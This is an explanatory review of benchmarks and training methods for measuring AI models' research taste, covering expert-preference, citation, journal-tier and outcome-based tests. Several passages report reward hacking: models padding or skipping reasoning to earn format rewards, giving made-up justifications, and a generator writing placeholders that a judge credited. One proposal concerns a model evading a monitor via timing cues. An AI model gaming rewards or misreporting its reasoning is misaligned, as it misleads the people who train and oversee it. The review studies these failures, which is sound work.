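Taste-Bench's great advantage is that its labels rest on what actually happened. But the record covers only directions somebody tried, and both options in a question may be poor. In the damaged-model question, the better option still left the error at 7.38, far above the original 2.55. A researcher with excellent taste might have rejected both and used the small model's table as a guide, an idea the agent itself had listed, but that choice would earn no credit on Taste-Bench.

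Anthropic's judge can assess an idea that nobody tried, but it has to predict where the idea would have led. It also judges with knowledge of which approach eventually worked, so it may overrate proposals that resemble that approach and underrate other routes to the same answer. Outsiders can't check its verdicts because the sessions are private. Pan and colleagues have published their questions and code, so their results are easier to check, but developers can also train models on the questions. Pan and colleagues have already done this with one model.

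Proposing a step is also a different skill from choosing one. Taste-Bench gives the model two options and tells it that exactly one is better. In the formula example, the hard part may have been thinking of trying every allowed function, but the question already includes that idea. An agent in the middle of a project also has to notice that it faces a choice. Anthropic's test is closer to real work in this respect, since the model has to come up with the next step itself. The most convincing test would carry out each proposal and record the result, but that would require new experiments for every answer, and the main reason to use old records is to avoid running them.

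## Measuring the choice of problems and proposals

Tests built on decision forks begin after somebody has chosen a project. Testing the choice of project is difficult because it requires a verdict on proposals that nobody has carried out. TasteVal avoids this difficulty by fixing the problems in advance. Researchers who do measure the choice have used four kinds of substitute for the right answer, and a high score means something different with each. The substitutes are experts' preferences, the papers a field published next, citations and reviewers' scores, and the results of carrying out the ideas.

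### What experienced researchers prefer

The TASTE benchmark, which Baig and colleagues released in August 2026, uses expert preference. They began with 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellowship programme for AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals, then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions. One question was how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. One of the proposals would measure whether working inside a monitoring system helps a model evade the monitor, since the model can observe things that the system's written description leaves out, such as small delays.

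Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 (a typical language-model idea) to 5 (something a full-time safety researcher might propose). Only 20 of their 1,071 scores were fives.

Four researchers scored each set of three proposals alone, taking about 90 minutes for five sets. They then split into two pairs, and each pair spent an hour discussing its disagreements on those sets, after which the researchers revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences only with those of the other pair, so two people who talked each other into a mistake would not have raised the agreement rate.

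| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All preferences | 53% | 49% |

Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so the researchers' first impressions showed almost no real agreement. Agreement was clearly better than chance only for preferences that a researcher felt strongly about after the discussion. Across all preferences, agreement fell slightly after the discussion. The rise from 59 to 68 per cent for strong preferences could be luck, because it rests on 76 comparisons before the discussion and 65 after.

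Recordings of the conversations show why the researchers disagreed. In 17 per cent of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent one didn't know about relevant earlier work, both of which a conversation can fix. But an hour's talk is unlikely to settle the 23 per cent of disagreements that came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, or the 21 per cent that came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently.

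For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and they limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. Other researchers agreed with the labels an estimated 77 per cent of the time, though that estimate could range from 70 to 82 per cent depending on which pairs the limit removed. Agreement was 83 per cent on the 50 pairs where one other person had scored both proposals. A single researcher supplied about 40 per cent of the labels, so the benchmark partly measures agreement with that person.

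### Telling the models from guessing

Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60 per cent, and the weakest of the 19 models scored about 41. A model that guesses on 92 pairs will rarely score exactly 50 per cent, and we can calculate how far it is likely to stray:

standard error = √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 92) = 5.2 percentage points

range for a guessing model = 50 ± 1.96 × 5.2, or about 40 to 60 per cent

All the models except Fable 5 scored inside this range, which is consistent with guessing. Fable 5 scored at its upper edge, but that could also be luck. If all 19 models guessed independently, at least one would get 55 or more of the 92 pairs right about half the time. The true range is also somewhat wider than 40 to 60, because the same proposal can appear in up to ten pairs, so misjudging one proposal can lower a model's score by several points.

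Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 wasn't guessing. Its score rose from 48 per cent at the lowest reasoning setting to 60 at the highest, and from 46 to 58 when it scored proposals one at a time. It was also right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the overall 60 per cent, Fable 5 got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right, which is much worse than guessing.

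In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question. The models focused on how well each proposal answered it, although the instructions told raters to judge the ideas instead. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models improved by 17 percentage points on these pairs. Their weaker performance with the question included looks like a failure to follow instructions, which may be easier to fix than poor judgement about research.

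Claude Opus 5 was near chance on TASTE, although its average on TasteVal was slightly above the human experts'. We would expect this if running experiments and judging proposals are separate abilities. But the uncertainty is about ten points either way, so Opus 5 could still have a modest ability that TASTE is too small to detect.

The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is probably real, although the comparison slightly favours the researchers, who had each discussed the proposals with a partner while the models worked alone. But the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, so their 77 per cent is hardly the best that people could do.

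A model with a high score on TASTE could give a researcher the sort of feedback a colleague would. The score wouldn't show that the feedback was right, because nobody has carried out the 50 proposals, and some of the less popular ones might have led to better research.

### Good designs, less interesting questions

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, the political scientists Hall and Myers (2026) compare AI models with James Snyder, a distinguished political economist. For their benchmark, SnyderBench, they gave 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste. Each model then had 15 attempts to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics. Together, the models produced more than 260 usable proposals.

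Human and AI graders compared these with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. The human graders were PhD candidates in American politics who didn't know Snyder's work well. For each pair, they chose the design that would more convincingly answer its own question. They also chose the proposal that would teach us more about something important, assuming nobody knew the answer yet.

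Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9 per cent of the time. Almost every other model from before 2026 also lost, but almost all the frontier models released since January 2026 have won. The early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, although the two groups usually differ in many other ways. The newer ones looked for natural experiments, in which events divide similar people or places almost at random, as a very close election does.

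The newer models mostly failed to win on the choice of question. People who doubt short-task training would predict this pattern, with experimental taste improving much faster than problem selection. But the models may have won on design partly because their questions were narrower. The design question covers only whether a study would answer its own question, and a narrow question is easier to answer convincingly than a broad one. Snyder also had to find real data and finish each study, while a proposal only has to look as if it would work.

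The result for the questions is also uncertain, because the human graders did not consistently agree on which were better. If everyone had chosen at random, the models would have won half the time, so some shared preference must have counted against them, and it may have come mainly from the AI graders. Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a question in political science means anything apart from who asked it. That can't directly explain these results, since the graders didn't know who wrote each question, but it may explain why the human graders didn't agree on a standard.

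*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compares proposals from people working with AI and from people working with each other. Expert reviewers scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.04 points higher on average, but the interval ran from −0.31 to 0.40, so the ratings don't clearly favor either group. The all-human teams did slightly better on feasibility.

### What a field did next

One way to judge AI systems' research proposals is to ask a few experts for their opinions. Another is to compare the proposals with what thousands of researchers went on to do. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), Zhong, Xu and colleagues had agents write proposals from the literature of four areas of AI research as it stood at the end of 2025. They collected more than 90,000 proposals from six models and compared them with the papers that people published between January and August 2026.

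They compared the reading behind each document as well as the idea in it. For any proposal and paper:

citation overlap = works that both cite ÷ works that either cites

If a paper cites 30 works and a proposal cites 20, with 5 in common, the overlap is 5 ÷ 45, or 11 per cent. Zhong and colleagues matched each proposal with its closest paper and each paper with its closest proposal, then combined the two averages. A group of agents therefore can't score well if all its proposals cover the same small part of the field.

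To compare ideas, a language model summarized each document's problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution. For each of these, another model judged whether a paper matched any of the five proposals nearest to it. Matches on parts that papers rarely share, such as the research plan, counted for more.

Researchers in the same field don't agree much by these measures either, so Zhong and colleagues also compared the 2026 papers with one another. In machine learning systems, the papers scored 20.8 per cent on citations and 13.6 per cent on ideas. The agents scored between 2.5 and 4.9 per cent on citations. Averaged over all four areas, agents reached about 26 per cent of the human level on citations and 18 per cent on ideas. They remained far below the human level even when they wrote up to 17 times as many proposals.

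These were mostly small or inexpensive models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do better. But greater capability didn't obviously help. The two oldest models reached about 26 per cent of the human level on ideas and the four newer ones about 14 per cent, even though the newer models' training data may have included some of the 2026 papers.

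Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents can find the problems a field works on but not the approaches it takes. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compares AI-generated ideas with a human-written paper and reports a similar pattern. The ideas fully matched 24 per cent of the checklist items about the paper's problem, but only 5 per cent of those about its method.

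This does not necessarily contradict SnyderBench, where the models were better at design than at choosing questions. Most problems have many reasonable solutions, so any two researchers are more likely to share a problem than an approach. The human papers in machine learning systems shared a problem with a close neighbour 28 per cent of the time and an approach only 4 per cent of the time. The raw percentages therefore exaggerate how much of the difficulty lies in the approach. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model, reached roughly a third of the human rate on every part, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell further below the human rate as the parts became more specific. SnyderBench's graders also judged whether a design was good, while these comparisons show only whether it matched somebody else's.

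### Whether departing from the field is bad taste

One of Zhong and colleagues' examples shows how a sensible idea can be counted as a miss. Some large language models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Fetching an expert that isn't in fast memory slows the model down. In a 2026 paper, researchers retrained the router to prefer recently used experts. One AI proposal was almost the same and counted as a match. Another proposed leaving the model unchanged and predicting which experts the router would select, so that the system could fetch them early. It counted as a miss on approach, although the comparison doesn't show that it would have worked less well.

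Zhong and colleagues tested whether such proposals are overlooked opportunities. Eleven reviewers scored 96 AI proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without being told which were which. Half of the documents had a counterpart in the other group. The table shows how far below the papers the AI proposals scored on average, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Overall rating | Feasibility | Expected success |
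|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals that match a paper | 11 points | 8 points | 15 points |
| Proposals that match no paper | 11 points | 15 points | 26 points |

They conclude from these results that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions. The reviewers did expect them to fail more often, which is evidence against them, but their average overall rating was only slightly lower than that of the matched proposals, at 37.9 against 39.2. Researchers also try many ideas that don't work and usually don't publish them, so an idea that matches a paper has probably already worked for somebody. An unmatched proposal could have low odds of success just because most new ideas do. The reviewers could also often tell which texts were proposals. They labelled 86 per cent of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39 per cent of the papers.

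A stronger reason not to equate matching with taste is that it ranks the six models in nearly the opposite order from expert reviewers. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among the models that matched the fewest but received the highest rating, 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5.

Some departures from a field's own choices also have practical value. If a field is about to pursue an idea anyway, a laboratory whose AI system suggests it gains only a little time. The most valuable suggestion may be one that the field would otherwise have reached five years later, but IdeaTaste would count it as a miss because its record covers only eight months. Szegedy's experience of having good ideas dismissed as useless suggests how a field could overlook such an idea. Still, most ideas that nobody pursues are unpopular for good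 reasons. A low score on IdeaTaste shows that a model's choices are unusual, but it takes a further test to tell whether they are bad.

### Citations and reviewers' scores

Citations record which published work other researchers found useful, so they are a closer measure of value than agreement is. *TastyBench*, posted on LessWrong in December 2025, ranks 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gained citations over 15 months. Models read short descriptions of two ideas, without the results, and picked the more promising one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about equally badly at recovering the ranking. The post gives no human score, so people might be just as bad at it. Every paper in the sample had also been published and cited at least 20 times, so the test doesn't measure whether models can recognise a bad idea. A paper may also attract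 citations because its authors are famous or had a lot of computing power.

Citations can also serve to score new ideas. Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, had Llama-3.3-70B write 200 ideas using literature from before June 2023, then looked for similar papers among 27,589 from the following 30 months. Each paper's impact was:

impact = 0.6 × citations, scaled from 0 to 1 + 0.4 if a leading conference accepted it

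Each idea received the impact of the best paper it closely resembled, or zero if it resembled none. Ideas that the model wrote after searching the literature averaged 0.297, and those it wrote without searching averaged 0.119. Another language model, acting as a judge, gave the two groups almost identical marks, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the ideas written after a search, those the judge considered more novel tended to score lower on impact.

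Jiang infers that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. That may be true, but the method would produce some of this correlation anyway, because a truly novel idea is less likely to resemble any paper from the next 30 months. Jiang acknowledges this bias towards conformity. Llama's training data also runs to December 2023, so it may have included papers from the first six months of the period that the ideas were supposed to anticipate. Jiang treats this overlap as a safety margin, but it could have let the model match papers it had already seen. The comparison between the two groups is less exposed to this problem, since the same model wrote both.

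*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) scores each AI-generated idea by the citations of papers on similar subjects. These scores were 21 per cent lower than those of human papers that built on the same earlier work. The measure is weak, because when the same method was applied to human papers, its estimates had a correlation of only 0.155 with their actual citations. Gong and colleagues have used publication records for training as well as testing.

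Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a narrower test, *SoundnessBench*, from 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They removed the results and asked 12 models whether the proposed experiments could properly test the hypothesis. The labels came from the soundness scores that conference reviewers had given the full papers.

| | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | Difference |
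|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 91.8% | 74.0% | 17.8 points |
| Strict instructions | 36.2% | 19.9% | 16.3 points |

The strict instructions told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. The models then approved far fewer proposals, but they were no better at telling good ones from bad, since the difference between the approval rates for the two hardly changed. GPT-5.4, the best judge under ordinary instructions, rejected every proposal under strict ones. It can recognise an obvious flaw, though. When Ho and colleagues swapped in experiments that didn't fit the hypothesis, its approval rate fell from 77 per cent to 1 per cent.

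The conference reviewers had seen the results, which may have influenced their scores. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without the results, and compared the models' answers with these verdicts too. The models still approved 65 per cent of the unsound proposals. From the published percentages, we calculate that the researchers and the reviewers agreed on about 260 of the 327, or 80 per cent. Soundness is easier to agree on than importance, perhaps because an experiment can be sound even if its question is unimportant.

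### What happened when people carried out the ideas

All of these standards judge a proposal without testing it. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) had researchers carry out the proposals. In an earlier study, experts and an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, had written ideas for new ways of prompting language models, and reviewers had scored the AI's ideas higher. The new study recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea on a topic they knew. Of these ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from the AI.

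The researchers didn't know where their idea had come from. They had three months, spent an average of 103 hours on it, and wrote a four-page paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the central method. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the source, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. These are the average scores out of 10:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
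|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI's ideas lost their lead. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures and ended slightly lower on each. With only 43 projects, the final differences could be due to chance, so the study shows that reviewers had overrated the AI's ideas, but it doesn't show that those ideas were worse than the human ones.

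The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Before the experiments, they often assumed that a method would work and judged how exciting that would be. One wrote that an idea would be worth publishing if the experiments showed significant improvements. Afterwards, they could see that a method hardly beat a simple alternative, needed too many resources to run, or lacked a comparison with earlier work. Some AI ideas also included overambitious plans. One was exciting largely because it proposed recruiting native speakers of several languages to judge a model's answers. The researcher had to use a language model as the judge instead, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers replaced the human evaluation in six AI ideas, but the AI ideas' scores still fell more than the human ideas' scores when Si and colleagues excluded those six.

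On most measures, an idea's score before the work was done correlated only weakly with its score afterwards. The AI ideas that seemed most exciting at first tended to end up less exciting than the others. This casts doubt on every benchmark that uses first impressions as the right answer, including TASTE and SnyderBench. The doubt applies especially to SnyderBench's result on study design, because the advantage of the 2024 model's ideas was that they looked convincing on paper.

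Execution is the best of these standards, but it also has limits. Si and colleagues tested a single AI system, which is now more than two years old, on prompting ideas that one person could finish in three months. Current models may be much better at anticipating practical problems. The researchers who carried out the ideas couldn't abandon a failing method, though knowing when to abandon one is part of taste. The final scores also came from reviewers, who could see whether a method had worked but not whether anyone would use it later.

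Carrying out all 50 proposals in TASTE would also take about 33 person-years, since each was meant for two people working for four months. Agents that can run well-specified experiments could greatly reduce this work and make the same comparison practical for newer models.

### What "superhuman taste" could mean

On a benchmark of expert preferences, a score above the human one doesn't show superhuman taste. To see why, suppose that every pair of proposals has a right answer and that two researchers independently find it with the same probability, *p*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

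agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

The 77 per cent agreement on TASTE gives a *p* of about 0.87. A perfect judge would then match one researcher's labels only 87 per cent of the time, because the other 13 per cent are mistakes. A model that scored 95 per cent would have to be reproducing some of those mistakes. This could happen, because when Baig and colleagues showed models sample ratings, the models often just checked which techniques particular researchers favoured.

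The assumption of independence is generous, because researchers who trained in the same places and read the same papers probably share some errors, which raises their agreement without making them right. A judge who avoided those errors could score lower than one who shared them. For the researchers' first impressions, where agreement was 53 per cent, the formula gives a *p* of only 0.62. If people agree no more often than chance, as may be the case for SnyderBench's questions, it gives 0.5. The graders may then be guessing, or the questions may have no right answer, and the scores aren't enough to tell which.

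*TastyBench* concludes that frontier models in 2025 didn't have superhuman taste. Its evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 with the citation ranking when it could read each paper's full introduction and methods, and did much worse when given only a short description. But nobody had measured how well people do on this task, so these scores can't show whether the model is better than people.

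The two largest causes of disagreement between researchers in TASTE are whether a technique will generalise and how to weigh importance against tractability. An experiment can eventually show who was right about whether a technique generalises, and a model that is right more often than the best researchers would deserve to be called superhuman. When researchers weigh importance and tractability differently, a model can side with one of them or give reasons that change their minds, but it can't outperform them both because no experiment can settle the question.

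## Training judgement from recorded outcomes and human verdicts

A research project can take months to produce a result, but developers can train a model on thousands of finished projects by hiding each known result, asking the model to predict it, and scoring the prediction at once. This provides a verifiable reward and removes much of the delay that makes judgement hard to train. Since 2025 several groups have trained models on such records, and most report large gains on examples the models had never seen. But the choice of label matters as much as the size of the gain, because a model trained on citations learns what gets cited, which may not be the same as what is good.

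### Which of two ideas works better

The most objective label is the result of an experiment. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from conference papers and recorded which method had won on more benchmarks. In one pair, both methods tried to make a language model ignore its safety training. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on 6,000 pairs and added an agent that searched earlier papers. The model had to predict the winner from descriptions of the methods, without seeing their results. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one method had appeared after GPT-4.1's original training data ended. An answer counted only if the model gave it regardless of which method was listed first. Accuracy rose from about 52 per cent to 77.

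Experts found such predictions very hard. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers to judge 45 of the pairs, with five researchers judging each pair. The majority vote picked the winner in 22 pairs, and the trained system picked it in 29. Using the answers of the best-scoring expert on each topic, chosen after the fact, would have raised the experts' score only to 27. With so few pairs, the system's lead is uncertain. If we treat the two results as separate samples, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5 percentage points behind the experts to 36 ahead.

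Authors seldom publish a new method that loses to older ones, so a model could do well by always picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found that their system was about as accurate when the older idea had won. They also had a language model suggest other shortcuts, such as preferring the more specialised method, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81 per cent of the time when a shortcut pointed to the winner and 69 per cent when it pointed to the loser. The shortcuts therefore influence the system but don't explain most of its accuracy.

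The pairs all come from published papers, which rarely include ideas that failed completely. Wen and colleagues therefore also tested the system on unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for Si's study of ideas before and after execution. It was right on 21 of 33. Coin tosses would do at least as well about 8 per cent of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the skill extends to unpublished ideas.

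In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) tried the same thing with much smaller models. They collected 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards for language tasks and trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They trained one version only to name the winner. They trained another on some written explanations and then by reinforcement learning, with 3 points added for a right answer, 3 deducted for a wrong one, and up to 1 more added for using the required format. The table shows how often each version was right in both orders.

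| | Language leaderboards | Newer results from other fields | Test set from Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 25% | 13% | 20% |
| Trained to name the winner | 77% | 46% | 63% |
| Trained to reason first | 71% | 49% | 67% |
| GPT-5, highest reasoning setting | 61% | 46% | — |

In the first column, the small model scores much higher than GPT-5, but the test ideas come from the same years and leaderboards as the training ideas, so the model may have learned which families of methods tend to win there. On newer results from other fields, such as speech synthesis, it leads GPT-5 by zero to three points. As on Taste-Bench, part of the gain in every column may come from more consistent answers rather than better judgement. The last column is the best evidence that the skill transfers, because another group built that test.

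Rewording the winning idea hardly affected the trained models' predictions, although most of the models favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs. Their explanations were less reliable than their predictions. One version stopped reasoning and still received the reward for correct format. When Mule and colleagues penalised answers shorter than 600 characters, it repeated three or four sentences to reach that length. Another version justified its choices by calling one idea more recent, although the descriptions had no dates.

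Wen and colleagues also tried training GPT-4.1 on its own explanations, keeping only those that led to the right answer. Accuracy was 48 per cent, compared with 77 per cent from training on labels alone. They suspect that a model with near-chance accuracy often reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. A model that already has the answer might give better explanations.

### A teacher that knows the answer

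Pan and colleagues used this idea to train a model on the decision forks in Taste-Bench. One copy of Qwen3.6-27B serves as the teacher and another as the student. The teacher receives the question and a short description of the better direction, then generates reasoning that ends in that choice. The student receives only the task, the work up to the fork and the two options. Training adjusts the student, token by token, until it tends to produce the teacher's reasoning without being given the answer. At the fork about login settings, for instance, the teacher would be told that selecting five fields worked better, and the student would have to learn to derive reasons for that choice from the task itself.

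The study split the 390 engineering questions into two groups with no tasks in common. Each student model trained on one group and answered the other. The share of unseen questions answered correctly in both orders rose from 30.0 to 47.9 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56.9 per cent on the same questions without this training. The student models also memorised a good deal, since their accuracy on single answers to the questions they had trained on rose from 48.6 to 92.9 per cent.

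The untrained model's score complicates the result. Only 42.7 per cent of its individual answers to the unseen questions were right, which is worse than tossing a coin. Taste-Bench contains many forks where the worse option looks better, so this isn't surprising. If all its answers were readable, we can work out how often it was wrong in both orders:

wrong in both orders = 100 − 30.0 − 2 × (42.7 − 30.0) = 44.6 per cent

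Reversing every answer from the untrained model would therefore have scored 44.6 per cent, close to the student's 47.9. The student may have learned real judgement, or it may partly have learned to reject whichever option looks right at first. Rejecting that option helps at decisions where agents tend to go wrong, but it would hurt at ordinary decisions, where the obvious choice is usually correct.

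Pan and colleagues then tested whether the student's choices help an agent finish its work. They took 41 programming tasks that the student hadn't trained on and wrote a note for each fork, describing the situation and naming one direction to take and one to avoid. An untrained copy of the same model attempted the tasks with and without these notes. It succeeded on 14.6 per cent of tasks with no advice, 33.7 per cent with the student's advice, and 39.0 per cent when the advice was right at every fork. The student's advice therefore gave 78 per cent of the benefit of perfect advice.

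Much of that benefit may have come from the notes themselves. Pan and colleagues had found the forks in earlier runs on the same tasks, so the agent learned from the notes where the difficult decisions would come and what the serious options were. An agent on a new task would have to discover both. None of the three conditions used advice from the untrained model, so we can't tell how much the training added. The student's individual answers to the unseen questions were right only 62 per cent of the time, which also suggests that a note can help without very good judgement behind it. The experiment concerns programming, and Pan and colleagues didn't train on the 112 research questions, so it is only indirect evidence that research taste can be trained in the same way.

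### What gets cited

Citations give far more training examples than experiments do. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built 720,341 pairs of papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had many more citations. The models read the titles and abstracts of both papers, reasoned about them, and received a reward of 1 for picking the more cited paper and 0 otherwise. Training raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy on 1,000 unseen pairs from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent.

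The skill carried over surprisingly well. On papers from 2025, after the training period, accuracy rose from 71.7 to 83.1 per cent. A version trained only on computer science improved from 64.4 to 70.9 per cent in physics. The main version also improved from 76.8 to 88.5 per cent at predicting which of two conference submissions reviewers had scored higher. Gains of 8 to 12 points remained when Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same academic or on closely matched topics, so famous authors don't explain the improvement.

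However, an abstract usually reports whether the method worked, so a model that reads one is judging a finished result as well as an idea. A researcher choosing a project has no results yet. The model's reasoning can also be more about how much attention a paper will get than about its merit. In one example, the model picked a paper on a training algorithm over one on synthetic data, partly because algorithms stay relevant longer in a field where data pipelines change often. That is a sensible way to forecast citations, but it doesn't show which project was more worth doing.

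Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, object that comparing papers with different goals lets a model rely on popular topics or the phrasing of results. They extracted each paper's goal and idea, left out the results, and sorted the papers into five classes by citations per year. The 8-billion-parameter model they trained put 48.0 per cent of unseen papers in the right class, against 27.7 per cent for GPT-5 and 20 per cent for guessing. This only partly solves the problem, because citations per year still depend on how busy a subfield is, so a model can infer a lot about the class from the goal alone. That doesn't help it choose between two ideas with the same goal.

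Without special training, GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 per cent on Tong and colleagues' main test, judging only 11 fewer pairs correctly than the trained model. So a stronger general model can do about as well at this kind of judgement as a smaller model trained for it. This supports the view that taste comes with general capability, at least where taste means predicting what other researchers will cite.

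### What journals accept

Journal rankings seem to support the opposite view. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) reduced published articles to short pitches giving the research question and theoretical framing but no methods or results. They labelled each pitch with the standing of the journal that had published the article, using four tiers. They then fine-tuned models on a few thousand pitches in each of eight social sciences and tested them on newer articles. In management, the best fine-tuned model was right 59.2 per cent of the time. Eleven frontier models averaged 31.1 per cent, slightly above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members reached 41.6 per cent by majority vote, excluding the 31 of 120 pitches on which their votes tied.

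Gong and colleagues conclude that general progress doesn't supply this judgement and that models need examples of what institutions chose. But most of the frontier models' difficulty disappeared when they compared two pitches instead of assigning each one to a tier. GPT-4.1 picked the pitch that had done better 76.0 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 84.3 per cent after it. It could already rank ideas fairly well, and much of what it lacked was knowledge of where the field draws the lines between tiers. Six of the eleven frontier models never put any pitch in the lowest tier. The experts had a similar problem, agreeing moderately on the order of the pitches but hardly at all on the exact tier. They also had to judge without the methods and results that an editor normally sees, and without thousands of labelled examples to learn from.

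The fine-tuned models may also have learned to recognise journals. The management articles came from 19 journals, each with a fixed tier, and journals specialise. A model could learn which journals usually publish which kinds of question without learning whether a question is good. Gong and colleagues argue that if surface clues were enough, untrained models would do better than chance, but those models haven't seen which clues go with which tier. When they tested the management models on the other seven fields, average accuracy was only 32 to 38 per cent, so most of what these models had learned was specific to management.

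Other checks suggest that the models had learned more than wording. GPT-4.1 still scored 49.2 per cent when Gong and colleagues cut the pitches down to short statements of the idea, although the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5 to 33.3 per cent. A Qwen3 model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7 per cent on the new ones, compared with 58.3 per cent for a version trained on recent data. The model trained on older articles put about 50 per cent too many pitches in the top tier, probably because the best journals have since become harder to get into. So the label partly measures competition for space in journals. Gong and colleagues also warn that the models may inherit journals' preference for incremental work over novel work.

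Reinforcement learning with written reasoning reached 40.3 per cent here, well below fine-tuning on the labels alone. Tong and colleagues' success with citations shows that this doesn't always happen. But this result and those on predicting experiments suggest that a model can learn to recognise promising work before it can explain what makes the work promising.

### What one researcher likes

Researchers often disagree about ideas, so some groups train on one person's verdicts at a time. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two PhD researchers each rate 2,000 AI-written ideas on a five-point scale. They then trained a separate *reward model* for each researcher, which predicts that person's ratings and can later provide the score in reinforcement learning. On requests held out from training, the models ordered pairs of ideas as the researcher had in 77 per cent of cases for one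 researcher and 80 per cent for the other.

However, each researcher's model predicted the other's ratings almost as well, with about 75 per cent accuracy in both cases. Most of what the models had learned therefore applied to both people, and only two to five percentage points of accuracy came from personal differences. Reward models trained on ratings from three language models predicted the two people's ratings less accurately, at between 46 and 67 per cent. Those models also received a literature review that the human-trained ones didn't, so the comparison isn't exact, but an AI system's taste seems to be a poor substitute for a particular researcher's.

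Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, needed much less data from each person. They first trained a general model of which proposals look promising, using verdicts from a panel of language models that could see how the research had turned out. They then adjusted it to each of seven quantum-algorithm researchers, using only 15 comparisons from each. On ten further comparisons per person, weighted by the person's confidence, the adjustment raised the score from 0.680 to 0.693, or roughly one extra right answer in 70. The general model therefore accounted for nearly all of the final score.

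Two of the researchers made opposite choices on some of the same pairs of proposals, and the adjusted models reproduced more of these disagreements than simpler versions did. This is useful for a system that suggests projects to a particular person. But if one proposal in a pair really is better, a model that agrees with both researchers must choose the worse proposal in one of the two cases. High accuracy on this task therefore shows that a model can learn a person's preferences, but not that those preferences are good.

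### Training a generator to please the judge

A trained judge can score thousands of ideas with little compute, so an obvious next step is to use its scores as the reward for training a model that generates ideas. The judge's mistakes then matter much more. A mistake on a test affects only one answer, but during training the generator learns to produce more of whatever scores well, including ideas the judge overrates.

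To see how quickly this can happen, imagine that honest ideas earn the reward 20 per cent of the time and a trick earns it 90 per cent of the time. The generator starts by using the trick in one attempt out of 100, so about 96 per cent of the rewards go to honest ideas. If each round of training makes both kinds of attempt more common in proportion to their success, then:

tricks per honest attempt after *n* rounds = (1 ÷ 99) × (0.90 ÷ 0.20)ⁿ

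After four rounds, the generator uses the trick in 81 per cent of its attempts, and only 5 per cent of the rewards go to honest ideas. The judge has not changed, and it would have looked reliable in a test at the start.

Something similar happened in *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026). The generator received a research question from a published paper and had to propose a solution. A judge compared the proposal with the paper's abstract and gave a reward if the central method matched. The generator learned to write very long ideas and very vague ones. It also learned to write a placeholder instead of an idea. The judge then filled in the missing idea from the abstract in its own reasoning, concluded that it matched the paper, and gave the reward.

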